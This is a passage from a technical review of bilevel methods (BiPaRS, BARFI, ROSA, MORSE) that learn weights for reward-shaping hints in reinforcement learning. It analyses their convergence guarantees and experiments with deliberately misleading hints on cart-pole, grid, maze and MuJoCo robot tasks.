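The training-run objective in *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* has no such bias, provided the runs are as long as the training the designer intends. The method replaces each reward with a random one whose mean is the original reward. If rewards lie between −2 and 2, a reward of 2 becomes +4 with a probability of 0.75 and −4 otherwise. The weights then affect training only through these probabilities. To estimate the outer gradient, the method multiplies the improvement in true return over the run by a score that measures how much more likely the run's random rewards would become if the weights changed slightly. It never differentiates through an update, but the score adds up noise from every reward in the run. It also cannot help when no sampled policy earns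 any true reward, because the improvement, and therefore the gradient estimate, is then zero.

### What the convergence theorems prove

The zero-weight argument holds only if the outer loop finds the global optimum. Most recent theorems guarantee only that the loop approaches a stationary point, where the outer gradient is zero. In the two-action task without an entropy bonus, every weight except 0.5 is a stationary point, including a weight of 1, at which the agent always chooses the wrong action.

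Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, treat reward shaping as one case of a general two-level problem. Liu and Zhu (2025), in *UTILITY*, learn weights for a hint extracted from an agent's own mistakes. The table shows how much computation is needed to bring the squared outer gradient below ε, ignoring constants and logarithms. For the penalty method, this is the gradient of the combined objective described below.

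| Work | What it reaches | Cost | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Stationary point of a penalized problem | λ/ε outer steps, where λ is the penalty strength | Finite task, regularized inner loop, smooth values, every state reachable under every policy |
| Zeng and colleagues, fixed bonus | Stationary point of the problem with the bonus | ε⁻³ samples | Finite task, starts in every state, invertible Hessian, no flat regions |
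| Zeng and colleagues, shrinking bonus | Stationary point of the original problem | ε⁻¹⁰ samples | The same |
| Saxena and colleagues | Stationary point, up to approximation errors | 1/ε outer steps, ε⁻² samples | No flat regions in the inner loop, no action probability near zero |
| *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* | Stationary point for a finite training run | ε⁻⁸ samples, with inner accuracy also ε | Simulator that can return to earlier states, bounded smooth rewards |
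| Liu and Zhu | Stationary point; global optimum in the limit | Slightly more than ε⁻² outer steps; no rate for the global result | Smooth rewards; finite task for the global result |

When ε is 0.01, ε⁻² is 10,000 and ε⁻¹⁰ is 10²⁰. These are upper bounds, and the algorithms may do much better on a given task.

The outer gradient can be small even when the weight is bad. With a bonus of 0.1, the squared outer gradient at the starting weight of 1 is about 8 × 10⁻⁷. A guarantee that an algorithm will reach a squared gradient below one in a million is therefore met before the first step, when the agent chooses the right action once in 22,000 episodes.

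#### The penalty method

Shen and colleagues merge the two loops into a single objective. They take the true return and subtract λ times the inner loop's shortfall, which is how much weighted reward the policy gives up compared with the best policy for the current weights. In the two-action task the shortfall is p(2z − 1) for weights above 0.5, so the combined objective is

p − λp(2z − 1)

At a weight of 1 and any λ above 1, the best choice is p = 0, which scores 0. Small changes in the weight leave that score at 0, so this is a local optimum in which the agent always follows the bad hint. The global optimum scores 1 and occurs at any weight up to 0.5. Shen and colleagues prove that global and local solutions both carry over to a slightly relaxed version of the original problem, and the local ones include this failure. Their convergence theorem adds a small regularizer to the inner loop and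 guarantees only a stationary point, so the result still depends on the starting point of the search.

The penalty strength λ also affects how much computation the method needs. Keeping the shortfall below δ requires λ of order 1/δ, or 1/√δ for a second type of penalty based on the values of single actions. The method needs a nearly optimal policy for the current weights at every outer step, and the theorem's step count excludes the episodes needed to estimate the gradients.

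#### Assumptions that limit the fading

Several proofs rely on the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition*, which rules out flat regions away from the optimum. It requires half the squared gradient to be at least μ times the shortfall from the optimum, where μ is a single positive constant for all policies. Without an entropy bonus, the two-action task does not meet this condition. At a weight of 1, a policy that chooses A 99 per cent of the time is 0.99 short of the best weighted return, but its gradient is only 0.0099, so μ can be at most 0.00005. At 99.9 per cent the limit is 100 times lower, and no positive μ works for every policy.

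An entropy bonus restores the condition in finite tasks if the policy also keeps every action above some minimum probability. Saxena and colleagues assume such a minimum directly by bounding the logarithm of every action probability. This limits how far the correcting signal can fade, which is the main danger with a misleading hint. The theorem still applies when the minimum is very low, but the constants omitted from the rates become very large, while a high minimum prevents the agent from ever committing fully to the right action. Their bound also includes errors that more samples do not remove, which arise when the policies and value estimates cannot represent the exact solution.

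Yang and colleagues need no extra assumption about the inner loop. For finite tasks with an entropy bonus, they show that the equation for the best achievable values is a contraction, meaning that applying it once shrinks any error to at most γ times its size. The values, the best policy and the outer gradient are therefore always well defined. The gradient may still be tiny, and their convergence rate is again for reaching a stationary point.

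Zeng and colleagues come closest to the original problem by shrinking the bonus size τ in proportion to k^(−1/20), where k is the number of iterations. At that rate, halving the bonus takes about a million iterations and dividing it by ten takes about 10²⁰. Their proof also assumes that the inner Hessian stays invertible by a fixed margin for every τ. In the two-action task, the Hessian at the inner optimum is −τp(1 − p), which goes to zero with τ, so the theorem for the original problem does not cover even this task.

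#### A proof of global optimality

Liu and Zhu prove the only global result in the table. Their method starts with a trained agent that performs poorly and infers a reward r̂ under which its behaviour would have been optimal. The hint is the difference r − r̂ between the true and inferred rewards, with a learned weight for each state and action. A constraint limits how often the new agent may repeat choices the method has flagged as mistakes. For a finite task, they prove that the true return approaches the maximum as the numbers of outer and inner steps go to infinity.

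The theorem gives no rate, and the permitted outer step size is at most (1 − γ)³/8, or about 10⁻⁷ at a discount factor of 0.99. It also relies on an unstated assumption, because the constraint can rule out the best policy. The method flags a choice as a mistake if another action had a higher value under the old policy. Suppose one action leads to a room where the old agent found a reward of 10 only 5 per cent of the time, and another gives a reward of 1 immediately. Under the old policy the room is worth 0.5, so the method can flag entering it, even though the best policy enters it. If the constraint allows no flagged choices, the agent can never reach the maximum. Setting the weight to zero does not avoid this, because the constraint still applies.

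Even with global optimality, the weights may invert a bad hint rather than switch it off. Liu and Zhu's inner loop has a fixed entropy bonus of 1. With that bonus, inverting the hint in the two-action task gives a higher true return than switching it off, as in the section on BiPaRS. The true return approaches its maximum of 1 only as the weight goes to minus infinity.

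## Experiments with deliberately misleading shaping

None of these theorems guarantees that an agent will recover once it starts following a bad hint. Experiments with BiPaRS, BARFI and ROSA therefore used deliberately bad hints or other lures and measured how well the agent still did on the true reward. These experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and all use small tasks.

### A reversed hint on cart-pole

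In Hu and colleagues' cart-pole task, an episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart strays too far from the middle or 200 steps have passed. The true reward is −1 if the pole falls and zero otherwise. The agent chooses the direction of each push and, in one of the task's two versions, also the force. The researchers trained every method for 1.2 million steps with each of 20 random seeds and scored it by the average number of steps per episode.

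The first shaping reward was a helpful one that gave the agent 0.1 for every push towards the side on which the pole leaned, since this moves the cart back under the pole. When the agent chose only the direction, PPO reached about 170 steps without the shaping reward and nearly 200 with it, whether the reward was added at full strength or weighted by BiPaRS. When the agent also chose the force, the shaping reward made little difference. In that setting, BiPaRS raised the average weight from 1 to 1.5 with meta-gradient learning and to 1.8 with the incremental version. Learning the weights did not hurt performance, but it was not clearly better than adding the reward at full strength.

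The reversed hint gives the agent a shaping reward of −0.1 for the same pushes, which it needs to keep the pole up. At a weight of 1, making these pushes in half of the 200 steps reduces the discounted return by about 9, while dropping the pole immediately reduces it by only 1. Balancing is therefore the better choice only at weights below about 0.11.

When the misleading shaping reward was simply added to the environment's reward, the agent did poorly throughout training, but BiPaRS recovered. When the agent chose the force, both meta-gradient versions reached about 180 steps, close to PPO without shaping, while explicit mapping reached 130. When the agent chose only the direction, the two meta-gradient versions did better than PPO without shaping.

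They could do better because the weights turned negative, as the one-update gradient predicts. The reversed hint is the exact negative of the good one, so a weight of −1 recovers the good one. A reviewer of the paper by Hu and colleagues thought it slightly misleading to call such a hint harmful, since it contains a useful signal that only needs inverting.

Hu and colleagues also set the outer loop's learning rate according to whether the hint was good, which a designer would not normally know. They used 0.00001 for the good hint and 0.0005 for the reversed one, 50 times higher, so that the weights would quickly leave their starting value of 1. The agent might have followed the reversed hint for much longer at the lower rate, and noise might have spoiled the weights on the good hint at the higher rate. The paper reports neither combination.

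Another reviewer read weights as low as −100 from a plot in the submitted paper and asked whether the scale was logarithmic. The reading is plausible, because the weights moved by 0.5 to 0.8 with the good hint, at a learning rate 50 times lower. At a weight of −100, the agent would receive a reward of 10 for every push towards the lean. The penalty for dropping the pole was only 1, so the agent would learn almost entirely from the inverted hint.

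The comparison also included dynamic potential-based advice, which converts any hint into potentials and was meant to leave the optimal policies unchanged. With the reversed hint, it did as badly as plain addition. This is weak evidence against potential-based shaping in general, because Bahrpeyma reports that later work found the method's invariance argument incorrect. One of the 2020 reviewers had already raised this objection and complained that the reply did not address it.

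In a further test, Hu and colleagues kept the weights learned under the reversed hint and trained a new policy with them. The new agent learned much faster than the first and ended with a better policy than PPO without a hint. The final weights were therefore useful, and the slow start in the first test came from having to learn them. But learning them had already taken 1.2 million steps, which this comparison leaves out. A designer who suspected that the sign was wrong could have skipped those steps by trying a fixed weight of −1.

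### Random hints

The third shaping reward consisted of random numbers between −1 and 1, up to ten times as large as the earlier shaping rewards. Reversing the sign of a random reward doesn't make it useful, so the best response is to give it zero weight, which BiPaRS did not fully manage. When the agent could choose the force freely, the best version of BiPaRS, explicit mapping, reached about 170 steps, compared with about 180 for PPO without shaping. When the agent chose only the direction, all three versions peaked at 150, compared with 170 for PPO without shaping. BiPaRS still did better than adding the shaping reward unweighted.

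A reversed hint always pushes the policy the wrong way, which gives the outer loop a consistent signal. A random hint pushes the policy towards better actions about as often as towards worse ones, so its direct effects on the true return nearly cancel. This leaves only the general harm that noise does to training, which is a much weaker reason to lower the weight. Hu and colleagues add that similar states and actions can receive opposite hints. A network that gives similar states similar weights cannot correct for these contradictions.

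### One weight against many

A single weight is enough to correct the reversed hint. A reviewer of the paper by Hu and colleagues suggested a mixed hint, good on one side and bad on the other. The same reviewer predicted that a single learned weight might do better in the uniform tests, and asked to see how much the learned weights varied.

Hu and colleagues found that the weights learned under the good and reversed hints differed only slightly from state to state. Under both hints, in the version of the task with a free choice of force, the single-weight method learned faster and performed better than every state-dependent method.

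The mixed hint adds 0.1 to the reward for a push towards the lean when the pole leans right and subtracts 0.1 for a push towards the lean when it leans left, so no single weight suits both sides. The state-dependent versions did best with this hint, and the single weight did worse than it had with the uniform hints. The paper reports the result as learning curves, without final scores. The reviewer then raised the paper's rating from 6 to 7.

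One such test is enough to show that BiPaRS can learn different weights for different states when a hint requires them. It is weaker evidence of how well the method would find a boundary in a harder task, because here the boundary depends only on the sign of one of the four numbers that describe the state. The pole also leans both ways during ordinary balancing, so the test avoids the problem of rarely visited states.

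The mixed hint is difficult partly because the weight has to change sign at the upright position. A smooth weight function is therefore close to zero near upright, where a well-balanced pole stays most of the time, so it gives the agent little guidance there.

Hu and colleagues also plotted the weights that explicit mapping learned for 100 states with different pole angles and cart positions. The weights vary considerably with both. Whether the mixed hint is right depends on the angle but not on the cart's position, except perhaps near the edge of the track, where the agent may have to prioritize keeping the cart on the track over balancing the pole. Some of the variation with position may therefore be noise. Explicit mapping is also the version of BiPaRS that did worst with the reversed hint, and the paper has no such plot for the other two.

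It remains unclear how much the human-supplied shaping reward contributed. A reviewer proposed a comparison with a reward learned from scratch, but the reply described a run that kept the informative shaping reward and started its weights at zero. The reviewer said this was not the intended comparison.

### Advice to imitate the wrong controller

Gupta and colleagues tested BARFI on CartPole, in which an episode can last 500 steps and the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step. They tuned a controller, a fixed formula that sets each push from the state of the pole, to solve the task and then built their shaping rewards from it. The well-aligned shaping reward is +5 when the agent chooses the same action as the controller and −1 when it chooses a different one. The misaligned shaping reward reverses both signs.

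The experiments also used Mountain Car, in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley and receives a true reward of 1 only at the top. The well-aligned hint rewards pushing in the direction the car is already moving, and a partly aligned hint rewards speed. The table gives the true return with each hint.

| Method | CartPole, well aligned | CartPole, misaligned | Mountain Car, well aligned | Mountain Car, speed |
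|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487.2 ± 9.4 | 475.5 ± 15.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 ± 0.1 |
| Plain addition | 498.9 ± 1.0 | 9.04 ± 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.63 ± 0.1 |
| Potential-based | 8.98 ± 0.2 | 500 ± 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The agent scores 9.04 because it follows the misaligned hint. It receives a total reward of 2 for each action that differs from the controller's and −4 for each action that matches. An agent that always does the opposite of the controller drops the pole after about nine steps with a total of about 18, while 500 steps of good balancing would give it −2,000. At a weight of 0.1, balancing for a full episode would earn 250 and dropping the pole about 10, so a moderate reduction in the weight is enough to make balancing more rewarding.

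BARFI's recovery is more impressive because its warm-up uses the plain sum of the rewards, so the outer loop starts from a policy trained to drop the pole. But CartPole gives the true reward at every step, so even a misled agent has some episodes that last longer than others, and the outer loop can learn from the difference. Gupta and colleagues list one set of settings for each task, with no separate learning rate for misleading shaping rewards.

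With the well-aligned hint, BARFI scored about 12 steps less than plain addition. The uncertainty in BARFI's score is almost as large, so its protection against a bad hint reduces the score only slightly, if at all. The comparison does not include an agent trained on the true reward alone, so it does not show whether the 475.5 steps BARFI reached with the misaligned hint are as many as it would have reached with no hint.

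### Why the potential-based scores came out backwards

In CartPole, potential-based shaping failed with the helpful shaping reward and succeeded perfectly with the misleading one, although it is supposed to be safe with any shaping reward.

Gupta and colleagues used the hint f itself as the potential, although the hint depends on the agent's action and the original theorem covers only potentials that depend on the state. Their shaping reward is γf(s′, a′) − f(s, a), where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. They attribute the low score to the discount factor. If the agent matches the controller twice in a row, the shaping reward is 5γ − 5, which is negative and may discourage good actions.

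This effect seems too small to account for the result. At a discount factor of 0.99, 5γ − 5 is −0.05, while the agent earns a true reward of 1 for every step. The way the terms cancel over an episode has a much larger effect. Write f₀ for the hint on the current action and f₁, f₂ and so on for the hints on later ones. Leaving aside a small term at the end of the episode, the shaping rewards from now on add up to

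[γf₁ − f₀] + γ[γf₂ − f₁] + γ²[γf₃ − f₂] + … = −f₀

With a proper potential, −f₀ is the same for every action. Here it depends on the action and has the opposite sign to the hint. With the well-aligned hint, matching the controller subtracts 5 from the agent's return and differing from it adds 1. This 6-point difference makes differing the better choice unless it shortens the episode by more than about six steps. A single wrong push seldom does that, because the agent can correct it at the next step. The agent therefore learns to make the wrong push every time, and the pole falls after nine steps.

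The misaligned hint has the opposite effect. Matching the controller now adds 5 and differing adds −1, so the agent learns to copy a controller that solves the task, and the agent scores 500. This use of potentials inverts every hint. An agent can correct for this by adding the hint back when it compares actions, but Gupta and colleagues don't describe doing this.

In Mountain Car, the same inversion explains the zero with the well-aligned hint, because it discourages the agent from pushing in the direction of motion. The zero with the speed hint has a different cause, which is that speed is part of the state. This makes the hint proper potential-based shaping, which on average favors no direction, so the agent has to find the top of the hill without help.

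An agent with no hint would probably have scored close to zero too. If so, the speed hint helped even under plain addition, where the agent reached the top in about 63 per cent of episodes. But the hint doesn't reward the agent for finishing. In the standard version of the task, the car's speed can reach 0.07. An agent that swings back and forth for ever at an average speed of 0.02 collects 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2 in discounted hints, twice the reward for reaching the top.

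BARFI raised the score from 0.63 to 0.90 with the same hint. The difference is about twice its uncertainty, so the evidence is moderate. This result is closer to what designers need than recovering from a reversed hint. The reviewer who asked for the mixed hint in 2020 had argued that a bad hint can be turned off, and that the approach's real value would be in improving hints that are useful but imperfect.

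### Hints on the grid

On the grid with the centre bonus, where simply adding the bonus to the reward made the agent circle, BARFI learned to reach the goal. Its weight for the centre square turned the bonus into a penalty. The agent can avoid this penalty without taking a longer route, because 34 of the 70 shortest paths from the start to the goal bypass the centre. Gupta and colleagues' map shows only this weight, so the total reward for entering the centre, including BARFI's free term, is unknown.

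A second grid test used the shaping reward that is correct near the goal and misleading near the start. In the squares near the start, the reward equals the agent's distance from the goal in moves, and in the squares near the goal it is the negative of that distance. An agent that stayed at the start, eight moves from the goal, would receive 8 at every step, or 800 in discounted reward if the episode never ended, compared with a true reward of 100.

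Over 40 random seeds, BARFI learned weights that cancel the hint's rewards near the start, and the map of the weighted reward shows the intended pattern. Like the mixed hint on cart-pole, this hint needs different weights in different places, with a simple boundary between them. Gupta and colleagues compared BARFI only with plain addition, not with a single learned weight, so the mixed hint on cart-pole is the only test that compares one weight with many on a hint that is right in some states and wrong in others.

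### Distractions in a maze

ROSA builds its own shaping rewards, so Mguni and colleagues could not test it by reversing human-supplied ones. They instead used a Red-Herring Maze, where a large unexplored region is worthless and the goal is elsewhere. A method that pays the agent directly for visiting unfamiliar states kept rewarding the agent for exploring the worthless region. ROSA's Shaper mostly left shaping off there, and ROSA outperformed every other method in the comparison.

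Ignoring an empty region, as ROSA must, is easier than rejecting a human hint. Only the Shaper receives ROSA's novelty bonus, so the Controller gets no reward for entering the region unless the Shaper switches shaping on there. But BiPaRS and BARFI start with the bad hint at full strength and have to undo what the agent has learned from it. The novelty bonus also shrinks as the agent revisits a region, whereas a designer's bonus for entering a square stays the same on every visit.

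The map of the Shaper's rewards is only weak evidence that the Shaper learned the region was worthless, because it gets little information about how its rewards affect the Controller's learning. It may have stayed off there because the benefit of switching on did not outweigh the penalty for doing so.

Another maze has two exits, an easy one worth 0.5 and a harder one worth 1. The Controller at first went mostly to the easy exit, but later went there less often and reached the harder exit more often. Mguni and colleagues found that the Shaper had placed its rewards along the path to the harder exit. The reward at the easy exit is part of the true reward, so the maze tests whether the agent keeps exploring after a modest success, not whether a method can reject misleading shaping rewards.

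The maze experiments also don't include a direct comparison with BiPaRS on a misleading hint, because BiPaRS needs a hand-made hint and ROSA's experiments had one only for cart-pole.

### Switched off, inverted or outweighed

A high score on the true reward does not show how a method handled the misleading shaping reward. The method may have switched it off or inverted it. BARFI may also have kept it and outweighed it with other rewards.

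| Planted harm | What happened to the hint | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| BiPaRS, reversed hint | Inverted | Average weights became negative |
| BiPaRS, random hint | Incompletely neutralized | Scores below PPO without a hint |
| BiPaRS, mixed hint | Different weights in different states | Map of 100 states |
| BARFI, misaligned hint in CartPole | Unclear | Scores only |
| BARFI, speed hint | Unclear | Scores only |
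| BARFI, centre bonus | Inverted | Negative weight at the centre |
| BARFI, partly misleading grid hint | Cancelled near the start | Map of weights |
| ROSA, worthless region | No human hint to reject | Map of shaping |

In the clearest cases, the method reversed a bad hint by giving it a negative weight. No test shows a method reducing the weight of a bad human hint to zero and keeping it there. The random hint on cart-pole was the best test of this, because reversing a random hint doesn't make it useful, and BiPaRS performed worse there than the learner without a hint.

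BARFI's result in CartPole is compatible with all three outcomes. Suppose the misaligned hint keeps its full weight of 1 and BARFI raises the weight on the true reward to 10. An action that matches the controller then earns 5, and one that differs earns 11. The hint still favours the wrong action at every step, but 500 steps at 5 points are worth far more than nine steps at 11, so the agent balances the pole even with the hint at full strength. Gupta and colleagues describe BARFI as disregarding the misleading hint, but the scores alone are not enough evidence for that.

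### Harms that no test planted

Every planted hint that made plain addition fail was a gross error. In CartPole, the misaligned hint reduced the score from nearly 500 to 9. A subtler hint might reduce it by only 2 per cent, or 10 steps out of 500. BARFI's score with the misaligned hint has an uncertainty of 15.5, so a loss that small would be indistinguishable from noise. The outer loop would also have difficulty detecting it, because it estimates the true return from only three new episodes each time.

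The harm also appeared quickly in these experiments. A wrong push makes the pole fall within a few steps, and circling the centre keeps the agent from the goal in the same episode. By contrast, a hint that made a robot strain a joint might raise the true return for a long time before the joint failed. An outer gradient computed over one update would increase the weight on such a hint, and no experiment measured how long the method would take to correct it.

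A shaping reward can also speed up early learning and then hold the agent back. The speed reward in Mountain Car is the closest example, because the car needs speed to leave the valley but can also keep collecting the reward by never finishing. To handle such a reward well, the outer loop would have to raise its weight early in training and lower it later. Gupta and colleagues report the final success rate with the speed reward but not how its weight changed during training, so their results don't show that the outer loop can do this.

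The experiments also used only one hint at a time. Hu and colleagues' formula allows multiple hints, each with its own weight, and designers often have several. If a good hint and a bad one apply in the same states, the outer loop has to identify which one caused a change in the true return. Hints that tend to reward the same actions would be especially hard to tell apart.

No test combined a misleading hint with a true reward that the misled agent almost never earns. CartPole gives a reward for every step, and the cart-pole task used for BiPaRS penalizes every fall. On the grid, an agent that still makes some random moves can reach the goal by chance. Mountain Car has the sparsest true reward of these tasks, but its imperfect hint helps the agent earn it. The danger described earlier, that whole batches will contain no true reward and so give no signal to lower the weight, is therefore untested.

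## Trials on robot-control and game benchmarks

The BiPaRS, BARFI and ROSA papers also test their methods on larger tasks, several of which use MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which an agent controls the joints of a simulated robot. These trials, from 2020 to 2023, mostly went well. Results for the outer gradient were much less favourable in a 2025 study that gave the agent several hints at once.

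### A torque penalty on five robots

Hu and colleagues chose five MuJoCo robots: a swimmer, a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a humanoid and HalfCheetah, a flat runner with two legs. At every step the agent sets the torque on each joint. The true reward was the simulator's standard one, which mainly pays for moving forward. The hint was

f = w · (0.25 − average size of the torques)

where w is a constant for each robot that puts the hint on the same scale as the true reward. A robot that applies no torque collects 0.25w at every step. HalfCheetah's episodes don't end early, so it can collect the largest possible hint for 1,000 steps by lying still.

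Hu and colleagues ran each method with 10 random seeds for 3.2 million steps, or 4.8 million for the walker. They compared BiPaRS with plain addition, dynamic potential-based advice and RCPO, an algorithm that treats the torque limit as a constraint. With the hopper, the two meta-gradient versions of BiPaRS earned far more true reward than these three methods. The explicit mapping version did slightly worse but still beat all three. They report that BiPaRS adapted well on all five robots, but they list no agent trained on the true reward alone, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the hint's harm remained.

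The torque curves give some idea of how BiPaRS used the hint. BiPaRS raised the torque for the hopper and the walker, but only slowed its decline for the swimmer and HalfCheetah. The hopper's torque first fell and then rose again, as one would expect if the agent followed the hint until the outer loop weakened it. The weights could range from −1 to 1, so the outer loop may also have inverted the hint and rewarded the robot for using torque. Returns and torques alone can't distinguish weakening from inversion.

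Each robot had only one shaping reward, and it was unhelpful. A reviewer of the paper by Hu and colleagues suggested adding a roughly useful one, such as the height of the humanoid's head.

### When the designer wanted the penalty

Another reviewer questioned whether removing the torque penalty was a success, writing that if the outer loop learns to undo the penalty, that "just gets us back to square one". Hu and colleagues had taken the penalty from the work that introduced RCPO, which used it for safety. A designer may accept a slower robot in return for gentler movements.

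Hu and colleagues acknowledge in the published paper that the penalty was originally a safety constraint, but say they cared only about the true reward. The experiment is therefore a valid test of optimization, but the comparison is unfair to RCPO, which is designed to respect a torque limit and gets no credit here for doing so.

The objection applies to every method with this kind of outer loop. The loop can't distinguish a mistaken hint from a safety rule that reduces performance, because removing either one raises the true return. Suppose a torque limit protects a motor but makes the robot 5 per cent slower. Unless motor damage lowers the true reward during training, the outer loop's objective favours removing the limit.

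The designer has to put every requirement into the true reward and use the shaping reward only for advice that the system may ignore. The standard MuJoCo rewards do this to a small extent by including a torque penalty. That penalty was part of the objective BiPaRS optimized, but the method could learn to ignore the larger torque penalty in the shaping reward.

### A control cost multiplied by four

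Gupta and colleagues drew this line in a different place. In their HalfCheetah trial, the true reward paid only for forward movement, and the charge for torque was the hint:

f = −c · (sum of the squared torques)

With the original value of c, plain addition and BARFI both learned to run. When c was four times larger, only BARFI and its unrolled version made progress. The curves are averages over 15 trials.

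A short calculation suggests why the larger penalty stopped the other learners. HalfCheetah has six joints, and random torques between −1 and 1 have an expected sum of squares of 2. At the simulator's default c of 0.1, the penalty for random movement is 0.2 per step, and the fourfold increase raises it to 0.8. An untrained agent earns almost nothing for forward movement, so the quickest way to improve its total is to stop moving. A trained agent runs far enough to outweigh the penalty, but to reach that point it must keep practicing through a long period when moving earns less than standing still. The penalty can therefore mislead the learner even if running is still the best policy under the plain sum.

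This result is useful, but it doesn't test state-dependent weights, because BARFI used constants here. The free term adds the same amount at every step of a fixed-length episode, which doesn't change how policies rank, so the result depended mainly on the hint's weight. A weight of 0.25 would restore the original penalty, and a designer could have found that weight by trying a few values.

### Games without a hint

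In larger trials, Mguni and colleagues ran ROSA on Cartpole and on the video games Gravitar, Solaris and Super Mario, where rewards are rare. In Super Mario, the agent can go hundreds of steps without a reward. ROSA clearly beat the best competing method on Cartpole and Gravitar and matched it on the other two. In Solaris, two methods that reward the agent directly for novelty started well and then deteriorated sharply, while ROSA maintained its score.

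BiPaRS was tested only on Cartpole because the games had no hand-made shaping reward for it to weight. The game results therefore show that ROSA can help an agent explore, but they provide no evidence about misleading shaping rewards.

The novelty bonus probably accounts for some of the gain. In a separate test on a 25-by-25 grid, ROSA did better with a neural-network measure of novelty than with a simple count of visits. ROSA still beat PPO when it had no bonus, so the bonus wasn't the only cause.

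### Several hints at once

Robot designers rarely write a single hint. A reward for a walking robot may have terms for speed, balance, torque and smoothness, and somebody has to choose a weight for each. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Multi-Objective Human Heuristics*, present a method for learning these weights called MORSE ("Multi-Objective Reward Shaping with Exploration"). The designer supplies the hints and a test of success, which scores each episode when it ends. The training reward is

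w₀(s) · (task reward) + w₁(s) · f₁(s, a) + … + wₙ(s) · fₙ(s, a)

where every weight may depend on the state. The outer loop adjusts the weights to raise the success rate, using the same implicit gradient as BARFI.

The researchers first tested the gradient alone on a harder version of CartPole, in which the cart must balance the pole and move to the right. The task reward is 100 for surviving all 100 steps. There are three hints: 1 for each step survived, 1 for each step spent far enough to the right, and −1 whenever the agent makes the push that a stabilizing controller would make. The last hint is misleading on its own, much like the one Gupta and colleagues deliberately added. With equal weights, it cancels the survival bonus on every step where the agent makes the stabilizing push.

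This experiment mixes a bad shaping reward with good ones, which the earlier experiments did not do. Training the weights with the outer gradient gave a success rate of 30 per cent. Resetting the weight network to random values after every five gradient updates raised this to 50 per cent, about as high as with the best weights from a grid search. Fixed random weights did worse than the outer gradient, with or without resets.

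Each figure is an average over ten seeds. If most runs either solved the task or failed completely, the comparison is roughly five successes against three, a difference that could easily be luck. The paper is also inconsistent about the task, because an appendix defines success by the cart's final position instead of survival. Xie and colleagues don't report the final weight on the misleading hint, so it is unclear whether the successful runs switched it off.

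They give two reasons for the weak result. First, success is so rare that the outer gradient carries little signal, the fading problem described in the section on guarantees. Second, when several hints conflict, a poor starting point can lead the weights to a local optimum, where every small change reduces performance even though a much better combination exists.

### A map with many peaks

To look for such local optima, the researchers drew about 100 random weightings of three rewards for the two-legged walker: one for staying upright, one for moving forward, and a penalty for torque. They trained a separate policy with each weighting and plotted its final performance as a surface over the weights. The surface has many peaks, so an outer loop that only moves uphill would stop at the nearest one.

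Some of the peaks may not be real. Two policies trained with identical weights often end with different scores, and with only one policy per weighting, this noise can't be distinguished from real peaks. Repeating each weighting with several seeds would have separated the two. The researchers also reduced three weights to two dimensions and interpolated between the points, so weightings that are far apart can appear close together.

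The map also covers only constant weights. State-dependent weights form a much larger space, which could have more traps or offer ways around the ones on the map.

### Restarting from unfamiliar weights

MORSE alternates between gradually improving the reward weights and switching to new ones. At regular intervals it checks whether the policy has stopped improving. If it has, MORSE abandons the current weights with a probability of one minus the success rate, so a policy that succeeds in 30 per cent of episodes has a 70 per cent chance of a restart.

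To choose where to jump, MORSE draws about 1,000 candidate weightings at random and scores each for novelty. It uses the same two-network method that ROSA uses to measure how unfamiliar a state is, but trains it on the weightings already used. MORSE then picks a candidate at random, with more novel ones more likely to be chosen, and resumes the gradient updates from there. It also erases the policy network so that habits learned under the old weights don't carry over.

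When an agent never succeeds, the outer gradient is zero and cannot help it improve. Restarts still can, because the probability of a restart is then at its highest.

Xie and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial surfaces, without reinforcement learning. The search had 100 steps to find the highest point, which scored 1. The table shows average scores.

| Search method | Smooth surface | Random neural network | Sparse sharp peaks | Average |
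|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient only | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Restart every 10 updates regardless of score | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| MORSE | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| MORSE with random jumps | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| MORSE with CMA, an evolutionary method | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Most of the benefit comes from jumping only when the score is low. A search that jumps regardless of the score keeps leaving good weights and does worse than the plain gradient method. Jumping to unfamiliar weights instead of random ones adds little. It does better only on the surfaces with sharp peaks, where scores varied so much across the ten seeds that the difference could be due to chance.

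### Eight robot tasks

The main trials used three MuJoCo robots and five tasks in Isaac Sim, a robot simulator that runs many copies of a task in parallel. The researchers compared MORSE with the outer gradient alone and with weights that human experts had tuned, with eight seeds for each. They describe the gradient-only method as equivalent to BARFI, although their reward has no free term and they don't mention a learned discount factor.

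MORSE beat the plain gradient on every task and came close to the performance of the expert weights. In the hardest locomotion task, a four-legged robot had to follow a commanded velocity. Its nine rewards covered forward and turning speed, vertical bouncing, tilting, body rotation, joint torque, joint acceleration, jerky actions and the time each foot spends in the air. In the hardest manipulation task, a robot arm had to lift a cube to a target, with five rewards for approaching the cube, lifting it, carrying it towards the target, placing it precisely and avoiding abrupt actions. The results are shown as learning curves without a table of final scores, so the gap between MORSE and the expert weights is hard to state exactly.

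The success thresholds also depended on expert weights. For each MuJoCo robot, the researchers trained a policy with the simulator's default weights, measured its behaviour and set the thresholds so that it would pass more than 90 per cent of the time. The Isaac Sim thresholds for actions also came from policies trained with expert weights. This guarantees that each task is solvable, but a designer with a new robot would have no such policy to measure and would have to choose the thresholds by judgement.

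The thresholds partly answer the objection about safety penalties. A MuJoCo episode counts as a success only if the robot reaches its target and keeps its torque cost within a limit at every step, so the outer loop can't gain by ignoring that limit. The success test for the four-legged robot offers less protection. It covers velocity tracking and jerky actions but leaves out joint torque, tilting and most of the other terms, so MORSE could drop the torque penalty altogether and still score perfectly.

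#### Weights with the wrong sign

The MuJoCo trials had an easy version, with weights between 0 and 1, and a hard version, with weights between −1 and 1. Xie and colleagues describe the hard version as a larger search space. It also tests misleading shaping, because giving a good shaping reward a weight of −1 is the same as reversing it and giving it a weight of 1. For example, a walker that starts with a negative weight on forward movement is rewarded in training for moving backwards.

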